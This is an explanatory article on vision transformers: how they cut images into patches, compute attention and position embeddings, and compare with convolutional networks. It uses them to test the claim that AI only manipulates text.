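# Vision transformers and the claim that AI only manipulates text

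## What does the claim that AI only manipulates text say, and how did transformers come to images?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, using almost the same architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that a ViT could match or beat the best image classifiers of the time if it was trained on enough images. Models derived from it are now used for tasks as different as outlining objects in photographs and predicting the weather.

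The vision transformer matters to an argument about modern AI in general, because people often say that AI only manipulates text. It is an easy thing to believe. Most people meet the technology as a chatbot, and The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, points out that in casual use "AI" often just means large language models (LLMs), the networks underneath chatbots. But the claim is hard to assess as it stands, since people can mean at least four different things by it:

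1. Neural networks only produce text.
2. The transformer is a language machine, and other uses of it are a stretch.
3. Today's assistants handle pictures, sound and everything else only by way of language.
4. Whatever these systems handle, they rearrange forms without any grip on meaning.

The claim that neural networks only produce text is more careless wording than a considered position. Even Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a severe critic of language models, doesn't hold it. Bender's lecture slides explain "generative AI" as a cover term that also includes systems for audio, images and video.

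The idea that the transformer is a language machine and the idea that assistants work only through language often appear together. In a November 2025 essay for The Verge, which beSpacific's *Large language mistake* excerpts, Benjamin Riley wrote of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that "at their core they really are models of language". Riley was writing about products, not architectures, and mainly argued that "human thinking is largely independent of human language", as Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes him, so a better model of language need not be a better thinker. He may well be right about language, but his argument applies to Gemini only if Gemini is a model of language and little else, which is a factual question about how such systems work. The Yale Review essay quotes a line in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning set a similar condition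 with the word "alone": "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

The most serious of the four charges is that AI rearranges forms without meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained on form alone has "no way to learn meaning", and a UCLA Library (2023) notice for one of Bender's talks describes language models as "ungrounded text synthesis machines". They were writing about language, but a critic can extend the charge to pixels, so the existence of a network that classifies photographs does not by itself refute it.

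### Networks, training and tokens

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The idea dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logical units. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that this was in a sense the first artificial neural network. In a modern network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. The Yale Review essay is about language models, but it explains the idea using a network that takes in the pixels of a dog photo at the bottom layer and outputs the breed at the top.

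The network learns the rule for recognizing spaniels through training, without anyone writing it. A separate program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process, often for millions of examples.

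A language model is trained on stretches of text with the next word missing, and it outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. This is called next-token prediction, where a token is one element of a sequence, which in text is a word or part of one. The slogan that AI is "just a next-token predictor" comes from this training task. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the slogan confuses the task that shaped a network with the calculations the network ends up doing. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about either. The analogy shows that training on prediction doesn't by itself mean a model contains only word statistics, though it doesn't establish that the model understands anything.

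The transformer was developed for translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained their English–German model on 4.5 million pairs of sentences, split into tokens from a vocabulary of about 37,000. A network can't multiply a word by a weight, so the first step replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the standard model) that are adjusted during training along with the rest of the network. The layers then alternate between two operations. In attention, each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well their embeddings match. Then a small two-layer feed-forward network processes each token separately. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected the trained model, they found parts of it in which attention from the word "its" was sharply concentrated on a few other words, apparently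 to work out what "its" referred to.

Once the embeddings are in place, the transformer takes a list of vectors and returns a list of vectors, and nothing in that process is specific to words. If someone shuffles the tokens, attention gives the same outputs in shuffled order, so Vaswani and colleagues had to add numbers to each embedding to mark its position. They did not think of the transformer as only a language machine. They ended the paper with plans to extend it to "modalities other than text", including images, audio and video, though their evidence in 2017 covered only translation and the parsing of English sentences.

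### Convolution, and where the boom began

Neural networks processed images long before transformers existed. In 1989 LeCun, who now warns about systems that learn from language alone, worked with colleagues at Bell Labs to train a network to read handwritten zip code digits on US mail. It was an early convolutional network, a type that came to dominate computer vision only after 2012.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights called a filter, often 3 by 3, across the whole image. At each position, the network multiplies each value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products. These sums form a map showing where a small pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps, so the network progresses from detecting edges towards detecting whole objects.

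This procedure builds in two assumptions about pictures. The first is locality, meaning that the pixels that matter for interpreting a spot are the ones next to it. The second is that the same filter should work everywhere, since an ear can appear in any corner of the photo. If the ear moves, the network's response moves with it, a property called translation equivariance. Machine-learning researchers call such built-in assumptions inductive biases, and these two greatly reduce how much the network has to learn. A 3 by 3 filter over the three colour channels has 27 weights, whatever the picture's size. A unit with a separate weight for every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph would need 150,528, and what it learned about ears in one corner would be of no use in another.

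The drawback is that a convolutional network combines information from distant parts of an image only after many layers. In *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2019) treated both assumptions as crucial for images but called the local view a significant weakness, because recognising an object can depend on distant parts of the image. Attention lets two elements exchange information in a single layer, however far apart they are.

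Convolutional networks became famous through their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by people. The standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the usual score is the share of test images for which the network's first answer is the right label. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition and won by a wide margin. People usually date the deep learning boom from that result.

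The claim that neural networks only produce text gets the history backwards. The boom began with networks that took in pictures and put out labels, and fluent machine-written text came years later. By 2020, neural networks that could classify photographs were no longer new. Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed that the transformer, an architecture from translation, could do the same job with almost all of convolution's assumptions removed.

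### Attention meets pixels

Making every pixel a token is the obvious way to give a transformer a picture, but it requires a lot of computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. A sentence has a few dozen tokens, while a 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels and therefore some 2.5 billion pairs. The methods researchers tried before 2020 were all ways to avoid that much computation.

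Five of the transformer's eight inventors were among the first to apply it to images. In *Image Transformer*, Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues (2018) built a model that generates pictures one colour value at a time, predicting each from the values already produced. With three colour values per pixel, even a 32 by 32 thumbnail has 3,072 positions, and they judged attention across all of them impractical. They therefore borrowed locality from convolution, letting each position draw only on a block of positions around it. The model set a record for predicting ImageNet pixels, and when they used it to enlarge tiny pictures of faces, its output fooled human observers three times as often as the best earlier method. However, it was not designed to identify what a picture shows.

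For image recognition, most researchers kept the convolutional network and added attention to it. In *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks*, Bello and colleagues added attention across the whole image alongside the filters of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.7%. They started with the last layers, where the network has already shrunk the image to a coarse grid, and worked backwards until they ran out of memory. A version that used only attention did slightly worse than plain convolution, and the combination did best. As *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition* (2020) observes, attention in vision had until very recently been a complement to convolution.

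In *Stand-Alone Self-Attention in Vision Models*, Ramachandran, Parmar and colleagues (2019) went further and removed the convolutions. They kept the overall layout of ResNet-50 but replaced each of its spatial filters with attention, mostly over a 7 by 7 neighbourhood. The new network scored 77.6%, against 76.9% for the original, with 12% less computation and 29% fewer weights, although its attention was still local by design. When they mixed the two operations, the best networks used convolution in the early layers and attention in the later ones (80.7% in a separate comparison, against 80.2% with attention in all of those layers). They explain that a single pixel carries almost no information and looks much like its neighbours, so an operation that weighs elements by their content has very little information to use in the early layers.

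Restricted patterns of attention were also a poor match for machine-learning chips, which are fast at large, regular matrix multiplications. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give this as the reason that nobody had yet scaled such models up effectively and that older convolutional designs still held the records in large-scale image recognition.

OpenAI tried the opposite approach, leaving the transformer unchanged and shrinking the pictures. In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained the architecture of the text generator GPT-2 to predict the next pixel, and called the result image GPT. It had no convolution and no built-in information that images have two dimensions, and it processed each picture as one long row of pixels. To keep the row short, they cut the resolution to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels and reduced the colours to a palette of 512.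 A 48 by 48 picture makes 2,304 tokens (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

The training was self-supervised, so the task came from the data itself and needed no human labels. Given the top half of a picture, the trained network could produce a plausible bottom half. A linear probe was the more telling test. The researchers froze the network, took the numbers it computed for each picture, and trained a very simple classifier to name the object from them. If that works, the numbers must already capture most of what distinguishes one object from another. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the largest model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 76.5% for SimCLR, a convolutional network that also learned without labels.

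Image GPT is evidence against the idea that the transformer is a language machine. It used the GPT-2 architecture and was trained without any text, yet it learned a good deal about what kinds of thing appear in photographs by predicting the next pixel. In mid-2020, a defender of the idea could fairly reply that image GPT was much larger and needed far more computing than its convolutional rivals. The largest image GPT had 6.8 billion weights, while SimCLR had 375 million. A smaller image GPT took about 2,500 days of computing on a single graphics chip, while a convolutional model of similar quality took about 70. OpenAI itself presented the work as a proof of concept and said that the computing required ruled out practical use.

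(The approach did improve later. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners*, reached 90.0% on ImageNet, with a vision transformer that predicted ready-made "semantic tokens" where image GPT had predicted raw pixels. The tokens worked particularly well when they came from a model such as CLIP, which learned from images together with their captions, so that version can't count as learning from pictures alone.)

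Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) built the closest ancestor of the vision transformer to test a theoretical result. In *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, they proved that attention can do what convolution does. A transformer layer runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side, and nine heads are enough to imitate any 3 by 3 filter because each head can attend to one of the nine positions under the filter and retrieve the value there. To see whether training would produce this arrangement, they tested a small network of six attention layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Full attention over single pixels would have required too much computation, so they merged each 2 by 2 square into one token. In the early layers, the heads did learn to attend to a grid around each position, much like a filter.

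The network scored 93.8%, matching a small ResNet but using more than five times the computation. The tie is less impressive because that version's attention weights depended only on relative position, not on the content of the image, which made it close to a convolutional network. When Cordonnier and colleagues let the weights depend on content as well, as in an ordinary transformer, accuracy dropped to 87.1%. They suspected that the additional weights made the network harder to train. They also noted that full attention could not be applied to bigger images, because the table of attention scores grows with the square of the image's size.

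That design was limited to very small images, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe it as very similar to their own. They made the squares typically 16 pixels wide instead of 2, which let them use photographs of ordinary size. Their largest collection had 303 million pictures, compared with 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

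## How does a vision transformer turn a picture into a label?

A computer represents a colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels on each side, as 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three main models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, turns these numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class. It uses only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, and most of the computation would work unchanged on a sentence.

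### From pixels to 197 tokens

The program first cuts the image into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Fourteen fit along each side, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 patches, with no overlap and nothing left over. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of width $P$. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the program writes out in a single row.

The network then multiplies each row by a matrix of learned weights, $E$, to get the patch's embedding. In ViT-Base an embedding has 768 numbers, as many as the patch itself, so $E$ has 768 by 768 weights. The match is a coincidence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues based the model's dimensions on BERT, a text model from Google, and the next size up, ViT-Large, turns the same patches into 1,024 numbers each. Every number in the embedding is a weighted sum of the brightness values in the patch. One of them might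 be high, for instance, when the patch is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. All 196 patches share the same $E$, which is a remnant of convolution because applying $E$ to every patch amounts to sliding a 16 by 16 filter over the picture in jumps of 16 pixels.

Another vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence. Its 768 learned numbers are the same for every image, so at the start it contains nothing about the cat. As it passes through the layers it collects information from the patches, and by the end it summarizes the whole picture. The class token also comes from BERT, and the network can do without it. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried averaging the patch vectors instead, the results were very poor because the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was wrong. Once they corrected it, the two methods worked equally well.

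Finally, the network adds a position embedding to each of the 197 vectors. These are learned too, one list of 768 numbers for each place in the sequence, with the patches in reading order from top left to bottom right. Nothing in their starting values indicates that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. Training has to bring that out. In symbols, the input to the first layer is

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

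where $x^1$ to $x^{196}$ are the rows of pixel values and the semicolons mean "stacked on top of each other". The result is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns.

### What happens in a layer

ViT-Base has 12 layers. Each one takes in a table of 197 vectors and puts out another of the same size, in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

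MSA is multi-head self-attention, and MLP is the small feed-forward network. LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard average and spread so that they don't grow too large. The "$+\,z$" at the end of each line is a residual connection, which adds the output of attention or the feed-forward network to each vector instead of replacing the vector. This also makes deep networks easier to train, because the error signal has a direct path back through the additions.

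Attention begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

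where $D_h$ is the length of a query. The formula is easier to follow on a toy image with only four patches: 1 at top left, 2 at top right, 3 at bottom left and 4 at bottom right. Leave out the class token, and let the queries, keys and values have two numbers each. Suppose patch 1 has the query (2, 1), and the keys and values are as follows (all invented):

| Patch | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
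|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.171 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.084 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.703 | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 2) |

The model compares the query with a key by multiplying them number by number and adding the products. For patch 3, that gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. Dividing by √2 stops the scores from growing just because the vectors contain many numbers. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes them all positive, and divides by their total (24.06), so the weights add up to 1. Patch 1 takes 70% of its new information from patch 3, perhaps because one shows the tip of an ear and the other its base. The output for patch 1 is the weighted sum of the values: 0.171 × 1 + 0.703 × 3 = 2.28 for the first number, and 0.084 × 1 + 0.703 × 1 + 0.042 × 2 = 0.87 for the second. The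 same calculation with the queries of patches 2, 3 and 4 completes a table of 4 × 4 = 16 weights.

ViT-Base runs 12 attention heads in parallel, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, so that each head can match patches by different criteria. The 12 outputs, joined end to end, make 768 numbers again, and one more matrix mixes them.

Each head needs 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, or about 5.6 million for all heads in all layers. With single pixels as tokens, one head in one layer would need 2.5 billion, or 5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing*, Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues (2026) tried single-pixel tokens on satellite images of 256 by 256 pixels, and ordinary attention ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Newer software can avoid storing all the weights at once, but it still has to calculate each one.

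Vision transformers don't seem to need to compare every patch with every other. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let patches exchange information only through 64 learned go-between vectors. Their network scored 82.18% on ImageNet, compared with 82.30% for a network with full attention and the same training.

After attention, the feed-forward network expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function called GELU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, and reduces the result back to 768 numbers. Most of the model's weights are in these feed-forward networks. Each layer has about 4.7 million weights in its feed-forward network and 2.4 million in attention, and the 12 layers together have 85 million of ViT-Base's 86 million. The matrix $E$, the only part applied directly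 to pixels, has 590,000. So well under 1% of the weights are there because the input is a picture, and the design of the layers is not specific to pictures or to words.

### The label, and where the skill comes from

After the twelfth layer, the network sets the 196 patch vectors aside and keeps the class token's. A last matrix, the classification head, turns its 768 numbers into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "tabby cat" has the highest one, that is the label. (During pre-training, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a slightly larger head with one hidden layer.)

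At first the network's output is nonsense, and training on labelled photographs corrects it. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right label. With 1,000 classes, blind guessing gives each class a probability of 0.001, so the error is 6.9. The error falls to 3.9 when the right label has a probability of 0.02, and to 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.9. Training reduces the error by adjusting all the weights, including $E$, the position embeddings and the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues processed 4,096 images at a time, going through ImageNet 300 times but their largest collection only 7 or 14 times.

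### Taking the positions away

If patches 2 and 4 in the toy example swap places, two rows of the table also swap, but the sum for patch 1 stays the same. This holds for every token in every layer, so a ViT without position embeddings gives a photograph the same scores even if its patches are shuffled. If a cat and a dog each filled a whole number of patches, the network could not distinguish "cat left of dog" from "dog left of cat". Position embeddings solve this problem by changing the vectors that produce the queries and keys, so the same piece of ear has a different key in the top row than in the bottom row.

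Removing position embeddings, however, reduces accuracy at naming objects surprisingly little. In a quick test by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a simple classifier that learned from five labelled examples per class scored 64.2% with position embeddings and 61.4% without. Accuracy was almost the same whether the embeddings numbered the patches in one long line, by row and column or by relative distance. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, trained a ViT-Base on all of ImageNet and got 82.8% with position embeddings and 81.2% without. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports that a ViT without them does reasonably well, and that it copes better with shuffled patches. This makes sense because each patch still has its 256 pixels in the right arrangement, and patches showing fur, whiskers and half an ear very probably come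 from a picture of a cat.

Trained models do use position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) took four trained ViTs and moved the internal position information between patches without changing the image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. Apparently a network trained with position information relies on it and makes more errors when it is wrong, even though a network trained without it can learn to classify by other clues.

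### Larger photographs and new labels

Fine-tuning can adapt a trained ViT to a new task. Suppose the task is to sort photographs of pets into 37 breeds. The old head has the wrong number of outputs, so a new matrix of 768 by 37 weights replaces it. The new weights all start at zero, so the network initially gives every breed the same score. Dosovitskiy and colleagues needed only 500 training steps for their pets test.

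They also found that it often helps to fine-tune on larger images than the network had in pre-training. An image 384 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches of the usual size. Attention and the feed-forward network can process the longer sequence unchanged, but there are only 196 position embeddings for patches. These are arranged in their 14 by 14 grid, which is then stretched to 24 by 24, much as photo software enlarges a picture. A new position that falls between old ones gets a weighted average of their embeddings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that this stretching and the original cutting into patches are the only two places where they built in the fact that images have two dimensions. With the larger image, each head calculates 577 × 577 = 332,929 weights, over eight times as many as before.

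Stretching works less well if no fine-tuning follows. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of DeiT-III, a 2022 ViT with learned position embeddings, dropped quickly on images larger than the 224-pixel ones it was trained on. The paper's own model also has rotary position embeddings, a technique from language models, and showed no noticeable loss up to 512 pixels. The rotary method turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's row and column. The match between two patches then depends on how far apart they are, so "three patches to the left" means the same thing in a grid of any size.

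### Are patches words?

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* likens a picture to text in its title and states that "Image patches are treated the same way as tokens (words)". The comparison is accurate for the ViT's layers, which receive a list of vectors either way, but not for where the vectors come from or what the network outputs. It might still lead someone who sees the transformer as a language machine to count the ViT as another example.

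A text transformer gets a token's embedding by looking up the token's row in a fixed vocabulary. Before training, the rows for "cat" and "cats" have no more in common than those for "cat" and "treaty". A vision transformer instead uses $E$ to compute a patch's embedding as weighted sums of its pixel values. Making one pixel slightly brighter therefore shifts the embedding slightly, and similar patches have similar embeddings even before training. A vocabulary of patches would also be impractically large. Nguyen and colleagues put the number of possible patches of width $p$ at up to $256^{3 \cdot p \cdot p}$, which has 1,850 digits when $p = 16$.

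ViTs also divide their input differently from text tokenizers. Text tokenizers group letters that often occur together, so a common word tends to stay whole. A ViT divides an image along a fixed grid regardless of what the image shows, so a patch boundary can run through the middle of the cat's eye. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (2025) contrasts the two methods to argue for patches of varying size, since with equal patches a stretch of blank wall takes up as many tokens as a face of the same size.

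And a word has the same vocabulary entry wherever someone prints it, while the same spot on the same cat gives new pixels with every change of framing. Wang and Ma (2026), in *A Patch is More Than a Token*, fed a trained ViT the same patches in dozens of different crops and got a different output vector each time. The variation was quite orderly: a simple geometric model of 16 views of a patch accounted for 71% to 80% of the variation in 16 other views. (Words also get different output vectors in different sentences. The difference is that a word's starting point never varies.)

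The analogy is still common in teaching. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, uses the term "pixel vocabulary" and compares large patches to "visual words". This is a harmless way to explain its intended point, the trade-off between detail and the amount of computation, but a ViT contains no list of visual words.

The output is even less like text. A ViT runs once over the whole picture and produces 1,000 numbered outputs, whereas a chatbot's transformer predicts a token, adds it to the sequence and runs again. Output 207 stands for "golden retriever" only because people keep a list that matches the numbers to names, and they could translate that list into Finnish without changing the model's weights.

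People chose the 1,000 classes and sorted the photographs into them, so categories from human language shaped the training. A sceptic can fairly object to learning from labels on these grounds, but the network still isn't manipulating text, since it never processes a word.

### Systems that do turn pictures into codes

Some systems do give images a vocabulary. A recent example is Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate program replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 numbered codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. The codes follow the text tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the model learns from both by next-token prediction. At first it trains on pictures without captions, and the paper describes such a picture as being, to the model, "a text document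 in a language it has not seen before".

These codes are not words, so their use doesn't support the claim that AI only handles text. The program that assigns them learned to do so by reconstructing pixels, without captions or labels, so a code stands for a certain look that a small square can have, not for "ear". The released models take in these codes but produce only text. Models can also combine pictures with language without this step. Xu and colleagues mention that Google's Gemma 4 12B projects raw patches straight into the model's embedding space, much as a ViT does.

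Converting a block to a code also loses a lot of information. A choice among 131,072 codes carries 17 bits, while the block's raw pixels take up 6,144 bits. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a system that converts text, images and sound to codes, acknowledges widespread doubt that a finite codebook can adequately represent rich visual information, but reports competitive results.

*Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) tests whether image codes behave like words. In natural languages, word frequencies follow Zipf's law: the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Single image codes do not follow this law, although groups of three or more come much closer. Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence that image codes form a language, because earlier researchers had found the same kind of pattern in JPEG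 compression.

The word "token" came into machine learning from the study of language, and researchers kept using it when they moved to other kinds of sequences. A token can therefore be a syllable, a numbered code or a square patch of an image.

### Why 16 pixels?

If patches worked like words, one would expect them to have a natural size, below which they fall apart into meaningless bits. For the most part the experiments point the other way. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same size as ViT-Base on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with smaller and smaller patches. They also estimated what each patch size would cost for pictures of the standard size:

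| Patch width in pixels | Accuracy, 64 × 64 images | Tokens, 224 × 224 image | GPU-hours per pass through ImageNet at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.2% | 196 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 76.9% | 784 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 3,136 | 9.79 |
| 2 | 80.8% | 12,544 | 80 |
| 1 | 81.3% | 50,176 | 968 |

Accuracy rises as the patches shrink, all the way down to a single pixel, which is three numbers and not a word. Computing time rises faster. At 968 hours per pass, the customary 300 passes would take one graphics chip 33 years. The experiment on full-sized pictures therefore used a network that replaces attention with an operation that needs less computation. Its accuracy rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 84.6% with 50,176 single pixels, but this isn't evidence about attention, because the network doesn't use it.

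Nguyen and colleagues applied ordinary attention to single pixels in small pictures, using position embeddings that contained no information about a grid. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in 100 classes, the model scored 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with 2 by 2 patches.

The trend holds for other kinds of image. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) finds it in 12 collections of two- and three-dimensional medical images. Ligensa and colleagues find it when estimating tree height from space, where each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres of forest. In their work, larger patches leave a visible grid in the map, and the gain from smaller patches shrinks as the embeddings get longer.

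Smaller patches don't always improve results. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) describes ViTs that estimate how easily fluid flows through a material from black-and-white images of its pores. When the researchers halved the patch width from 16 pixels to 8, the networks stopped learning. They suspect that such small patches contain too little information, but that can't be the whole explanation. An 8 by 8 patch of pure black and white holds 64 bits, while a single colour pixel, which was enough for Nguyen and colleagues, holds 24.

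The reason smaller patches usually help is also less settled than it may look. Wang, Yu and colleagues argue that compressing an image into large patches loses information that the network needs. As evidence, they lengthened the sequence by interpolating between the embeddings of large patches. This gained only 0.1 points, while using smaller patches gained 4.2, which shows that extra tokens are useless if they contain nothing new. But in a network of this width, a 16-pixel patch goes in as 768 numbers and its embedding also has 768, so the projection need not lose anything. A more likely problem is that attention cannot compare one part of a patch with another, which leaves only the feed-forward networks to process the details inside it.

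If a network uses patches, its accuracy depends heavily on which pixels share one. Nguyen and colleagues took 224-pixel images and swapped 25,000 pairs of pixels, in the same way for every image, before cutting the images into patches. Each patch then held 256 pixels from all over the picture. Accuracy dropped from 82.8% to 57.6%, a far greater loss than from removing the position embeddings. So patches supply some of the locality that convolution used to build in.

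However, that isn't why the ViT succeeded where image GPT had struggled. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the number of tokens fixed and shrank the image and patches together, from a 224-pixel picture in 16-pixel patches to a 14-pixel picture in single pixels. Accuracy held up at first and then collapsed, because too little of the picture was left. Image GPT had the same problem, which the ViT avoided by using larger patches.

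## Did it beat convolutional networks, and what made the difference?

Large patches made whole photographs practical to process, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues could train on hundreds of millions of them. They used three collections: the standard ImageNet, with 1.3 million images; ImageNet-21k, which includes the standard set and has 14 million images in 21,000 classes; and JFT-300M, a private Google collection with 303 million images in 18,000 classes. They pre-trained each network on one collection, fine-tuned it for a smaller task and measured its accuracy on that task. They also removed copies of the test images from the pre-training data.

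### The 2020 results

The largest vision transformer tested, ViT-H/14, has 632 million weights (the H stands for "Huge") and uses patches 14 pixels wide. It was compared mainly with two convolutional networks. BiT-L is a much enlarged ResNet trained on JFT-300M with its labels. Noisy Student, which uses a newer design called EfficientNet, was trained on labeled ImageNet images and on JFT images without their labels. The table gives computing time in TPU-core-days. One TPU-core-day is one core of a Google TPUv3 chip running for a day. The 19-task suite, VTAB, allows only 1,000 training examples per task and includes medical and satellite images.

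| Network | Pre-training data | ImageNet | 19-task suite | TPU-core-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M | 88.55% | 77.63% | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | JFT-300M | 87.76% | 76.28% | 680 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 85.30% | 72.72% | 230 |
| BiT-L | JFT-300M | 87.54% | 76.29% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | ImageNet, plus JFT without labels | 88.4–88.5% | not given | 12,300 |

ViT-H/14 had the best accuracy, but it beat the better of Noisy Student's two scores by only 0.05 points, or 25 photographs in a test of 50,000. The fairest comparison in the table is between ViT-L/16 and BiT-L, which learned from the same images and labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that the ViT did better on every task, though their figures show the two level on the 19-task suite and only 0.2 points apart on ImageNet. They differed far more in training compute, with ViT-L/16 using about a fifteenth as much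 as BiT-L.

They warned that the fifteenfold difference in computing might not be due to the architecture alone, since the training schedule, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and other settings also affect how much computing a network needs. To control for these, they pre-trained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids, in which a convolutional network's output maps go into a transformer, for 7 or 14 passes over JFT-300M and counted the operations. On average over five test sets, the ResNets needed two to four times as much computing as the ViTs to reach the same accuracy, which is still a clear advantage for the ViTs but much smaller than a factor of fifteen. For instance, ViT-L/16 scored 87.12% on ImageNet after 1,567 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), while the largest ResNet scored 87.22% after 3,306.

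The hybrids did best when compute was limited. One reached 84.90% accuracy with 106 exaFLOPs, while a pure ViT needed 224 exaFLOPs to reach 84.15%. At the top of the compute range, a hybrid and a pure ViT tied at 87.12% with nearly the same compute. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect convolution to help at any size.

### Why the amount of data mattered

The ViTs' success depended on pre-training with large image collections. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned at a lower resolution than in the table, ViT-L/16 scored 87.1% after pre-training on JFT-300M, 85.2% after ImageNet-21k and 76.5% after ImageNet alone. With ImageNet alone, ViTs were a few percentage points behind ResNets of similar size, and ViT-L/16 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16, which scored 77.9%. A larger model doing worse than a smaller one is a typical sign of overfitting, in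 which a network learns peculiarities of its training pictures that don't carry over to new ones.

The three collections differ in more than size, so a second experiment used the same settings throughout on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million images. ViT-B/32, a ViT with 32-pixel patches, runs slightly faster than ResNet-50. It performed much worse than ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A larger ViT and ResNet showed the same pattern.

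Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain the difference in terms of inductive bias. Convolutional networks have locality and translation equivariance built in, and because these assumptions are mostly true of photographs, the networks don't need examples to learn them. A ViT has to learn them from examples, and with too few it picks up accidental patterns instead. With enough examples, it can learn whatever is true in the assumptions and ignore the rest. They summarized this as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". In the trained ViTs, some heads in the early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a small filter would, while others in the same layers attended to most of the image.

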